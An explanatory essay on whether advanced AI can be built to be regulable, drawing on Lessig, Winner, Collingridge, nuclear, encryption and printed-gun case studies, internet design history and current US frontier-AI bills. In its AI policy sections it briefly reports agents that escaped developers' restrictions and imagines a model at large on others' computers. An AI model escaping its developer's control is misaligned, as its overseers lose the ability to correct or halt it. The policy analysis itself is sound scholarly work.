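# Can Advanced AI Be Built to Be Regulable?

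## What does it mean for a technology to be regulable?

A technology is regulable when a public authority can find out who is doing what with it, compare that activity with a rule, and stop or change it. Passenger aircraft are highly regulable because they are large, carry registration numbers, and have to land. Private conversation is hardly regulable. Artificial intelligence lies somewhere in between, and its exact position depends partly on how companies build it.

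Lawmakers now discuss rules like this one: no developer may release a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until an independent evaluator has tested it. To see what must be true of the technology for this rule to work, we start with how a model is made.

### From training run to agent

A current AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers feed the function text, images and other data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

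Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are trained on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them in one data centre. "Compute" refers both to this hardware and to the amount of calculation it performs, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore aimed at frontier models and does not affect hobbyists.

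Training produces a file of weights. Running the model takes far less hardware than training it, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model or change its behaviour by training it a little further. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Either kind of model can work as an agent. Software gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the model works on a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

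### Who, where and what

The best-known account of regulability concerns the internet. In *Code Version 2.0*, a revision of his *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lessig (2006) defines regulability as "the capacity of a government to regulate behavior within its proper reach". He was responding to a belief, common in the 1990s, that governments could not control conduct online. He argues that to regulate well, a government needs to know who someone is, where they are, and what they are doing.

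His example is a law that bars children in Pennsylvania from pornography. To enforce it, officials must know whether a user is a child, whether that child is in Pennsylvania, and whether the material is pornography. The internet's original protocols provided none of this information, a design choice that companies later partly reversed for commercial reasons. Similarly, the post office carries letters without checking who sent them, but it could require identification at the counter. On this account, a technology's regulability depends on its design, which people can change.

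Design matters so much to Lessig because it is one of the four constraints on conduct he describes in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). Law threatens punishment by the state, and social norms threaten punishment by a community. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, his word for the built features of a physical or digital system, makes some acts easy and others hard or impossible. A solid wall, for example, prevents snooping. All four constrain smokers. Shops may not sell cigarettes to minors, passengers ask before lighting up in someone else's car, a pack costs money, and the smell of cigarettes limits where people can smoke them.

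A legislature can also use law to change the other three, and changing architecture can make visible conduct that officials could not see before. London's congestion charge is the clearest case in Lessig's book. The city required number plates that a camera could read, put up cameras, and then, in February 2003, began charging drivers £5 a day. After eighteen months, traffic in the zone was down 15 percent and delays were down 32 percent. The charge alone would have achieved little, because without the plates and cameras the city could not have identified who owed it.

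*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) argues that law and norms rely on incentives and sanctions, while design can remove the possibility of non-compliance. *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's introduction to a set of essays on Lessig's book, illustrates the benefit and drawback of design by comparing a speed limit with a speed bump, which enforces the rule but also slows ambulances.

*Regulation by Software* (2005) raises a more basic objection to Lessig's scheme, which is that he was wrong to treat software as a kind of architecture. Software applies its rules rigidly, it can hide how it works, users cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. Sudden failure matters most for AI, where many of the proposed controls would be code. A flaw in a licensing program could disable the same control on every chip that runs it, on the same day, whereas a wall usually gives way in one place. The objection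 does not refute the link between design and regulability, but it is a reason to examine how any digital control could fail.

### Five conditions

Who, where and what are all questions of knowledge, and the release rule needs more than knowledge. Working through it yields five conditions. They are a working test drawn from the example, and they go beyond Lessig's own account:

1. The authority can hold someone responsible.
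2. It can observe the relevant facts.
3. It can check those facts against the rule.
4. It can intervene in time to matter.
5. All of this still works when someone resists.

*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) lists work by Shen and co-authors, who started instead from two public-sector procurement checklists and looked for ways to make AI systems "regulatable".

Responsibility is the easiest of the five to satisfy in the example, because few organisations can keep 30,000 chips busy for three months. Rules are easier to enforce on a small group. When digital audio tape made perfect copies of music possible, the US Congress required recorder makers to install a chip that limited copies of copies, and Lessig attributes the rule's success to the small number of manufacturers. Proposals for AI also target small groups. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models,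 published a framework in June 2026 that would cover only firms that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Regulators can find such companies, and the companies have a lot to lose. It is much less clear who is responsible for a model after a stranger has downloaded its weights and retrained it.

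Observation is harder. A data centre of this size is difficult to hide, but from the outside it looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving an old one to customers. The number that the rule depends on is in the developer's own logs. A public release is visible, but use inside the company may not be. The rule as worded also does not cover internal use, so a developer could use an untested model in its own research for months without breaking the law.

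Some facts are much easier to check against a rule than others. An authority can determine whether a run passed 10²⁶ operations by counting, and whether the evaluator tested the same weights that the company released by comparing files, if it has access to both. Judging whether the test was any good is harder. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) warns, for medical AI, against simply applying Lessig's reasoning to systems whose outputs vary between runs on the same input and which keep changing after release. The second worry applies less to most frontier models, whose weights stay fixed between versions, but the first applies fully. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials).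 At a million similar requests a day, that would be about 3,000 failures a day. An authority can therefore get a yes-or-no answer on a rule about compute but only an estimate on a rule about behaviour, and lawmakers would have to say how good an estimate they require.

In June 2026 the US government intervened by forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. By the company's account, reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two models stopped on 12 June because of export controls, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. An authority can evidently halt a frontier model when the developer runs it on servers it controls and complies with the order. The episode is weak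 evidence about anything else. If the company had published the weights in May, an order in June would have reached only the company's own copy.

The last consideration is resistance, where the example is weakest. A developer could stop training just short of the threshold, split one run between two firms, under-report the total, or move the work abroad. A thief could steal the weights and release them. Lessig replies to this sort of worry that control need not be perfect to be effective. Locks, for example, are useful even though people can pick them.

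That reply applies to AI harms that add up from many small acts. If one London driver in twenty dodges the charge, traffic still falls. The reply applies much less well where a single evasion could do most of the damage, as with some of the harms named in AI legislation, such as the creation of a biological weapon. How well a control must resist evasion therefore depends on the harm as well as on the likely evader. The release rule has to prevent nearly all evasion if its purpose is to prevent catastrophe, while a rule against undisclosed chatbots in customer service can still work when many people break it.

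### Regulable, regulated, safe

A regulable technology may be entirely unregulated. Congress had passed no federal AI law as of October 2026, CNA reports, but the government had already used powers it held for other purposes to stop two models. A legislature can also pass a rule that nobody can enforce. Pennsylvania's ban, for example, would have been unenforceable on the internet of 1995.

Regulability also doesn't settle whether regulation is a good idea. Cato Unbound quotes Lessig as writing that "Government should push the architecture of the Net to facilitate its regulation". But in the 2006 edition, he also says he did not trust the American government of the time to regulate properly. Both positions are compatible with the same account of how design and control are related.

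Regulability is also distinct from safety. Cigarettes are among the most regulable consumer products, yet they kill people who use them as intended. An AI developer could fully comply with the release rule and still release a model that is dangerous in a way the evaluator did not think to test. A model could also be harmless without any authority being able to confirm it.

Regulability is different from control by the maker, and confusing the two is the mistake most likely to cause trouble. A company that can switch off its own model has control. A public authority has control only indirectly, if it can compel the company to act and can tell whether the company has done so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, tries to give the government this indirect control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the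 approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim. The report finds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, so for now the state relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. If the maker loses control, as has happened with agents that escaped their developers' restrictions, an order to the maker may accomplish nothing.

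### Which authority?

All five conditions refer to "the authority", so whether a technology meets them depends on which authority is meant. California can demand documents from a company in San Francisco but can do little about a model that an overseas laboratory trains and publishes. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These measures mostly help the states observe AI development. Senate negotiators want to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If that draft became law, a different government would regulate the models, but they would be exactly as regulable as before.

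Unlike other authorities, a court sees only what others bring before it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which would apply to Anthropic itself, that gives a court the power to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' summary, registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and all other federal agencies would be barred from suspending it. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The evidence would therefore have to satisfy a judge as well as an engineer. The timetable looks reasonable for a planned release, but three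 days and a hearing is a long time if an agent is already at large on other people's computers.

A treaty body would have the hardest task, because it would normally have no police and no jurisdiction over the companies, and would depend on what its member states let it see. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that those who do have power over AI have different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use it for a common goal. For the release rule to work between rival states, each would need evidence about the other's data centres that it could accept without relying on the other's word.

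## Are some technologies inherently resistant to oversight?

Lessig treats regulability as a matter of design, which people can change. That may not be true of everything. Nobody can redesign uranium, for example, or recall a published idea. Most of the terms for this argument come from two works published in 1980, an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner and a book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy.

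### Winner's two claims

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980), Winner first claims that a device's design can settle a political question. In his best-known example, the New York official Robert Moses built low overpasses over Long Island's parkways so that buses, and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them, could not reach his beaches. Historians have since questioned the story, partly because regulations already barred buses from those parkways.

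His tomato harvester is a stronger example. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost over $50,000 and so only made sense for large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though nobody needed to intend that result.

Winner's second claim is that some technologies require, or are strongly compatible with, certain political arrangements, however they are designed. His clearest example of a requirement is the atomic bomb, which he argues is so lethal that any society that has one needs a rigid, centralised chain of command to control it. Solar power is an example of compatibility. Its advocates say it suits a decentralised society better than large power stations do, though a centralised state can also install solar panels.

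Under the first claim, resistance to oversight belongs to one version of a technology, and another version might be easier to oversee. The harvester, for example, left inspectors with 600 farms to visit instead of 4,000. Under the second claim, a technology that worked only when people used it privately and independently would resist oversight in every version, but this is hard to show because it requires ruling out all the alternative designs. A technology that is merely compatible with such use only tends to resist oversight, and law can work against that tendency.

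The bomb also shows that a technology's inherent politics can lead to more oversight. Winner cites a legal study by Russell Ayres, which warned that widespread use of plutonium as a fuel would push governments to resort to wiretaps and searches to prevent theft.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argues that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know so little early on because young technologies are still changing, and their effects only show once people have deployed them widely and built other things around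 them.

Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow. Collingridge calls this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also blamed competition, because rivals racing to improve the same technology stop looking for alternatives.

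Collingridge argues that since mistakes are certain, people should rely little on prediction and prefer decisions they can correct. They should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. Genus and Stirling describe several related properties. Society can redirect a controllable technology quickly and at low cost. A flexible choice keeps other options available, and an error-tolerant one turns out nearly as well even if it was wrong.

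Suppose a country is unsure how much electricity it will need. It could build one 1,000-megawatt power station, or ten 100-megawatt stations one after another. If demand stalls after the third small station, the country can stop, having paid for only 300 megawatts. But by building small stations, it gives up the savings that come with building one large one.

This is an early form of designing for regulability, because it calls for engineers to preserve a later authority's ability to step in. The two aims can conflict, though. Small, cheap, independent units let each owner change course easily, but they also increase the number of owners a regulator has to find.

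Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money and nobody can tell early on how much to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring a kind of pollution they had not foreseen. Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting its effects. Croy replies that this gives no reason to think the flexibility is worth its price, and he recommends only that some of the options under development be correctable.

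He is right that Collingridge provides no budget, but some measures are cheap and useful against harms nobody has imagined. For example, a carmaker that keeps a list of its buyers can recall cars for any fault.

### Three cases

Governments have worried about nuclear material, strong encryption software and files for 3D-printed firearms, but the three differ in the features that matter most for oversight.

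| Feature | Nuclear material | Strong encryption software | Files for 3D-printed firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Uranium, and the plants that process it | None beyond an ordinary computer | None for the file; ammunition for the gun |
| Detectability | Mines and large plants are hard to hide | Outsiders can often see that a message is encrypted, but not what it contains | Downloading and printing happen in private; police can find the finished gun |
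| Number of actors | A few dozen states and companies | Hundreds of suppliers and billions of users | Anyone with a suitable printer |
| Cost of copying | A second bomb needs about as much material as the first | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the file; plastic, time and some skill for the gun |
| Separating harmless from harmful use | Partly possible, by the type and quantity of material | Almost impossible | Easy for a complete gun file, hard for single parts or for the printer |

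#### Nuclear material

In 1946, a panel under David Lilienthal advised a US government committee, chaired by Dean Acheson, on how to prevent atomic warfare. Its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, starts from the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The panel noted that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

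Physics also created the main obstacle. Much of the process for making reactor fuel is also used to make material for a bomb, so an inspector cannot tell from a plant what its owner intends. The panel cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, and it doubted that qualified people would want such dreary work. It concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security while nations ran their own plants.

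The panel proposed changing the rule so that compliance would be easier to check. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides nuclear activities into "dangerous" and "safe". Only an international agency would be allowed to do the dangerous work of mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and researching atomic explosives. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The panel thought that a country that seized this fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

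Under this scheme, an inspector would no longer have to judge anyone's purpose. If anyone other than the agency opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a "red light", as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it.

The panel correctly warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium, which undercut the idea of denaturing plutonium, although diluting uranium still works. The enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used a lot of power. The panel expected this to remain true but cautioned that it was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges now do the same job with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity, in buildings that are much easier to hide. Nuclear work was therefore detectable partly because of the engineering of the time.

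The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations. Most countries with nuclear industries now run their own plants under international inspection, which is close to the arrangement the panel had dismissed. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which is a failure by the panel's standard, but many more countries could have built them and have not. Inspection has helped limit the spread, but so have export controls, intelligence agencies and alliances.

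#### Strong encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try but adds almost no work for the user. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Nobody has proved that the leading ciphers can't be broken faster than by trying every key, but researchers have found no practical shortcut in decades of searching.

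Good uses of encryption are also hard to separate from bad ones for a mathematical reason. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* lists protecting trade secrets, personal records and diplomatic messages among its uses. The same operation protects all of these, and it would protect a drug dealer's accounts too.

The spread of encryption created other obstacles to oversight. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 other countries, 22 percent more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. It also counted 587 suppliers, two-thirds of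 them foreign, so shutting down every US supplier would still have left hundreds in business.

Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export controls had done nothing to reduce worldwide availability. A count of products can't establish this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The number of foreign products was also lower in 2016, after Washington had relaxed most of the rules, than in 1999, so the count does not follow policy in any simple way. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, partly funded the 1999 survey.

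The 1999 report also contains evidence that the controls had an effect, though perhaps not the intended one. German banks could not get strong enough encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat, a German company that offered it, came to hold half of the European internet banking market. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 US government study, which found that the controls may have discouraged American software companies from improving their products' security. The controls seem to have weakened the encryption that ordinary customers got by default, while anyone who looked for stronger encryption could find it.

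Defaults and control of the encryption keys are both design choices. When governments and technology companies argue about access to encrypted messages, they disagree about who should hold the keys.

#### Files for 3D-printed firearms

In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for 3D printing the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. Within days, the US State Department cited arms export rules and told the group to take the files down. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and begun posting copies elsewhere.

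Printed guns have little inherent resistance to regulation. Police can seize them, and they need ammunition, which an ordinary printer cannot make. A government can therefore still limit their use by strictly controlling ammunition, but this option is of little help in a country where shops sell ammunition freely.

Part of the difficulty comes from how legislators wrote the law. US federal law treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as the firearm. Someone who prints that part can generally buy the rest without a background check. Many European countries also control barrels and other pressure-bearing parts, which are harder to make from plastic. In 2020, a group of designers responded with the FGC-9, which requires no commercial firearm parts and has a barrel that the builder can make from steel tubing. People can therefore design around a control, but building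 an FGC-9 takes more work and skill than printing a frame.

Design can also help the authorities, if users cannot easily undo it. The Liberator's files included a slot for a block of steel, so that the gun would set off metal detectors as US law requires, but anyone building one could leave the steel out. Legislators in several US states have proposed requiring 3D printers to detect and block gun parts, much as many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes. Gun parts are harder to detect because a banknote has a fixed pattern, whereas a gun part may look like any other bracket or tube, and its maker can change the shape or print it in pieces.

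### How much of the resistance is inherent?

An obstacle to oversight is inherent only if no redesign could remove it without stopping the technology from doing its job. People can easily overstate what is inherent in a technology. *The Invisible Future* criticises *Wired* magazine for writing for years as though technology's own logic would, and should, determine where society goes.

The case for inherent resistance is strongest for technologies that consist entirely of information. The RSA cipher, a widely used encryption method, fits into a few lines of code, and in the 1990s protesters printed it on T-shirts. Any ordinary computer can run it. To stop people using it, a government would have to control either every copy or every computer, and the economy depends on computers for countless harmless purposes. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except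 encryption, and a more careful designer could not have avoided this problem.

The best reply is that information rarely does harm by itself. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience or access to secret designs to design an atomic bomb. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The knowledge needed for a bomb was already hard to contain, but enriched uranium and plutonium were not. Similarly, a 3D-printed gun needs a cartridge. When an authority can't control one stage, it can often control another, as Lilienthal's panel proposed to do by controlling mines instead of judging intentions.

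This reply works well for nuclear weapons and fairly well for printed guns, depending on how a country regulates ammunition. It mostly fails for encryption, because the product consists entirely of information. A government can still influence what encryption most people use, which is enough if it wants banks to protect their customers but not if it wants to read a careful spy's messages. Whether encryption is "inherently resistant" therefore depends on the rule someone is trying to enforce.

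Obstacles that come from a technology's spread are never inherent, since someone could have acted earlier, but they can be as permanent as obstacles that come from physics. If the State Department had contacted Defense Distributed a week sooner, it would have been dealing with one group and one website, though someone else might well have published a similar design later. Once the Liberator's files were out, Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes cheap to undo no longer helped, because no amount of money could have brought back 100,000 copies.

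## What did the internet's designers decide about identity and borders, and what followed?

The internet was at Collingridge's early stage, when a technology is still easy to change, for about twenty years, and its designers left an unusually full written record. They built a network that does not show who a sender is or which country they are in. Governments later obtained much of this information anyway, mostly from companies that had collected it for their own reasons.

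### What a packet carries

The internet moves data in packets, small blocks that travel separately. A one-megabyte file takes about 700 of them. Each packet begins with a header in a format called the Internet Protocol (IP), which every connected network accepts. In the version that became standard in 1981, the header is usually 20 bytes long. It holds the packet's length, a counter that stops the packet circulating forever, a code for the type of data inside, and the source and destination addresses. Machines called routers read the destination address and pass the packet one step closer. Clark and Landau suggest that a packet is more like a postcard than an envelope, because anyone who handles it can read it.

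An IP address marks a point where equipment connects to a network. The packet header has no field for a person's name, age or nationality, or for a country. An office may share one address, and a provider may later give the same address to another customer. A sender can also write in a false address, although replies will then go to the wrong place. Providers often have records of which subscriber had an address at a given time, but the packet does not carry that information.

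The header is so bare partly because of the end-to-end principle, which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out in a paper in the early 1980s. They argued that the computers at the ends of a connection should do the complicated work and the network between them should do little more than move data.

Their main example is copying a file. Even if every link in the network checks its own transmissions for errors, the file can still be corrupted when a computer reads it from disk or moves it around in memory. At MIT, a faulty machine that joined two networks swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million it handled, and programmers who had trusted the link-by-link checks found that their files had slowly become corrupted. The receiving computer therefore has to check the finished file against the original. Once it does, making the network perfectly reliable adds little except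 speed.

The same reasoning applies to identity. Whatever the network reports, a bank has to check that a customer may use an account, because somebody else could be at the customer's computer. But the principle only covers functions that the people at the two ends want. A police officer or a tax inspector is at neither end, and if both parties prefer to stay anonymous, neither will add an identity check.

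An identity layer would have put the sender's identifier in every packet. Receivers could then have refused packets from unknown people, and routers at a national border could have dropped packets from foreigners or from anyone on a list. Governments or telephone companies would probably have issued the identifiers, and each issuer would have become a chokepoint. To prevent forgery, the sender's computer would also have had to add a digital signature to each packet. Even a compact modern signature takes 64 bytes, more than three times the size of the packet's header, and the computers of 1981 were far too slow to sign and check every packet. An unsigned identifier was feasible then, but people could have forged it as easily as the return address on a letter.

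### What the designers remember

David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect from 1981 to 1989, recalls that its designers rejected an identity mechanism in the IP layer (Woods, 2026, *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark*). He believes it would have ended anonymous speech and probably enforced national borders online, which the designers wanted to erode. He still defends the thinking but says he would now be less absolute about it. He says that when states find a system lacks something they consider important, such as borders, they will "come in and do it anyway" and "break things in the process".

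*What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026) reports a second interview, in which Clark describes the early designers as "just twelve dudes in a room". The National Security Agency had a representative there, the Department of Defense funded the work, and the public took no interest. Clark says nobody ever fully solved identity on the internet, and that he could still fool people by impersonating someone in an email.

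The computer scientist Peter Denning remembers an earlier rejection of sender identification, at a University of Colorado seminar in January 1972, according to Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019). Participants discussed whether data crossing a network should carry something like caller ID. Denning wanted it because he could see packets arriving at his computers but not who had sent them. Most people in the room opposed it, and the view that people have a right to be anonymous prevailed.

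Both men were there, but they spoke more than thirty years later, and neither describes a worked-out design that the others rejected. Denning's meeting was a seminar on operating systems and did not set the network's rules.

Denning thinks the decision did harm, because knowing who starts an attack would prevent many of them. Clark disagrees. In *Untangling Attribution* (2011), he and Landau argue that an architecture linking people to packets "would be a mistake", given that the most serious threat to the United States was the theft of data by intruders in other jurisdictions. In *The problem isn't attribution* (2010), they describe this kind of attack, in which an intruder on machine A takes over machine B and uses B to take over machine C. With an identity layer, the packets arriving at C would identify the owner of B, who is another victim. To trace the attack further back, investigators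 would need records from B, which may be in a country that will not help them.

This is a good argument about skilled intruders, but it is weaker for someone who sends threats or spam from a home computer. Clark and Landau accept that attribution may be useful when one computer engages another directly, and they think IP addresses already help more in such cases than people had supposed.

### What the written record contains

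The designers did much of their work through Requests for Comments (RFCs), numbered documents that anyone in the group could write. The series began in 1969 with the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, which the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded. Sandra Braman, a communication scholar, read the first decade of RFCs for legal and policy questions. In *Technical Design of the Internet and the Law*, she counts at least two dozen, including spam, viruses and access in rural areas.

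Privacy came up most often, in about 17 percent (roughly 116) of the 685 documents that Braman (2010) examined in *Privacy for Networked Computing, 1969-1979*. The designers usually came to policy questions while trying to fix something else, as these examples from her studies show.

| Question | Technical problem that raised it | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | People without ARPA funding began to use the connected computers | Individual sites added account numbers, and the designers put off network-wide accounting |
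| Who is the user? | People logged in from computers elsewhere | Each site asked for a name and password; a proposal for a lifelong network identifier came to nothing |
| May a user be anonymous? | Sites wanted visitors to try their systems | Many sites gave all visitors the same log-in |
| Whose identity does a program have? | Programs contacted other computers on their own | They noted the problem without settling it |
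| Which country's rules apply? | Links abroad brought foreign tariffs and data laws | They took the tariffs into account, and a document of 1982 asked governments to make their data laws alike |

Some designers were openly political. One wrote in 1975 that he couldn't get excited about helping the CIA track which anti-war demonstrations he had attended in 1968. Others thought protection was unnecessary because they expected everyone on the network to run only "good" processes.

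The record therefore suggests that the designers knew identity was a political matter and that some of them valued anonymity. There is much less evidence that they deliberately debated regulability. When identity came up, they were mostly discussing passwords, bills and fraud. An early document proposed a "basic protocol law" under which no program could use a connection carrying another user's code. This would have tied connections to users, but its purpose was to let computers trust one another. Braman (2013), *The geopolitical vs. the network political*, mentions foreign law mainly as an obstacle to joining networks together, and describes no argument about whether a state should be able to enforce its laws on the people using those networks.

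These studies also cannot confirm Clark's memory of the IP layer. Braman's privacy study stops in 1979, two years before the IP standard appeared and Clark became chief architect. The engineers discussed much of IP's design in a separate series, the Internet Experiment Notes, and kept some documents unpublished for reasons of national security or intellectual property.

Cooper and Vidan (2022), in *Making the Unaccountable Internet*, follow the record up to 1990 and dispute the usual story that the end-to-end principle accidentally led to a network without accountability. They searched the RFCs for "accounting" and "accountability" and found that the engineers kept raising the subject and putting it off. Accounting first meant billing, then measuring traffic, then managing the network, and finally policy. By then, the engineers saw the lack of accounting as an obstacle to running the network.

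The best evidence for a deliberate choice is a 1988 paper by Clark, which lists the network's goals in order of importance and puts accountability for resources last of seven secondary goals. Clark explained that a military network has to put surviving an attack ahead of tracking who used what, and that designers of a commercial network would have reversed the order. The designers knew they were ranking accountability low, but in this list it meant keeping track of resources, which is different from identifying a speaker. Cooper and Vidan argue that the broader idea of accountability grew out of this narrower one, so neglecting the narrower idea shaped the broader one.

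In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet. MIT, the National Science Foundation and the network's governing board responded with ethics statements that made individual users responsible for good behaviour. Cooper and Vidan point out that these bodies did not call for changes to the network that would make misuse easier to trace.

Historians interviewed by Xconomy give two more reasons for the open design. Janet Abbate points to AT&T, which had fought for years to stop customers attaching anything to its phones, even a plastic cup that kept conversations private. The internet's engineers instead wanted a network to which anyone could attach anything. Bradley Fidler points out that the Defense Department was building a separate encrypted network at the same time, which it began designing in 1973 and had running by 1976. The government could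 tolerate an open research network more easily because it did not depend on that network for its secrets.

*Instability and internet design* (Braman, 2016) reports that discussion of social questions declined as the RFCs became more formal. In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's standards, declined to design for wiretapping. In 2004 the Internet Architecture Board took the position that resolving conflicts among providers, businesses, governments and users was not the IETF's job, even where a technical solution existed. By then the engineers were consciously refusing to make the network more regulable, whereas in the 1970s they had mostly postponed the question.

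### Can borders bind the internet?

Lawyers took up the question when the public came online in the 1990s. In "Law and Borders" (*Stanford Law Review*, 1996), David Johnson and David Post argued that territorial law makes sense only if a government has power over the people inside its borders, their actions mostly affect others nearby, those affected have a fair claim to make the rules, and anyone who crosses a border knows that the rules have changed.

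Johnson and Post thought the internet undermined all of this. An internet address did not reveal where a computer was. A web page was as easy to reach from Tokyo as from Toronto, so if effects gave a country the right to regulate, every country could regulate every page. A page's author would not know which laws applied. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users and the people who ran online services would make the rules. A user who disliked one service's rules could leave for another.

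Jack Goldsmith replied in "Against Cyberanarchy" (*University of Chicago Law Review*, 1998) that people online are still in some country. Letters and telephone calls had long crossed borders, and courts had methods for deciding whose law applied. A state could punish its own residents, seize a foreign company's local assets, and pressure local banks and internet providers. It could do little to someone with no presence or property there, so someone who published a web page did not in practice have to obey every country's laws. Like Lessig, he thought control could work without being perfect.

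In an essay published alongside Johnson and Post's, Lessig argued that whether the internet had borders depended on its code. It had few in 1996, but programmers could build them, and he expected commerce to provide the motive, because companies want to know who their customers are.

The three positions answer slightly different questions. Lessig was right about the factual question, that a website's ability to tell whether a visitor is in France could change. But changing the software cannot settle whether a French court should have a say over an American website, which is a question of legitimacy. Johnson and Post always had a stronger case that governments lacked the legitimacy to regulate the internet than that they lacked the power to do so.

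### France against Yahoo

In 2000 two French organisations, the International League against Racism and Anti-Semitism and the Union of Jewish Students of France, sued Yahoo in Paris. French law prohibits the display of Nazi insignia, and people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on the auction pages of Yahoo's American site. In May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to block people in France from reaching those auctions. Yahoo replied that it couldn't, because it had no way of knowing where its visitors were.

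The judge consulted three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the protocols that left location out. They reported that Yahoo could correctly locate about 70 percent of French users from their IP addresses. Registries hand out addresses in blocks, so anyone can list the blocks that belong to French internet providers. The method failed for customers of some companies, such as AOL, whose traffic appeared to come from the United States. Two of the experts estimated that Yahoo could identify nearly 90 percent if it also asked visitors to state their nationality. Cerf objected that people could lie and might consider the question an invasion of privacy.

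It also came out that Yahoo was already using location to show French advertisements to visitors from France, while telling the court that it couldn't use location to obey the law.

In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, but said the French order was not the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court agreed in 2001, on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling the free-speech question.

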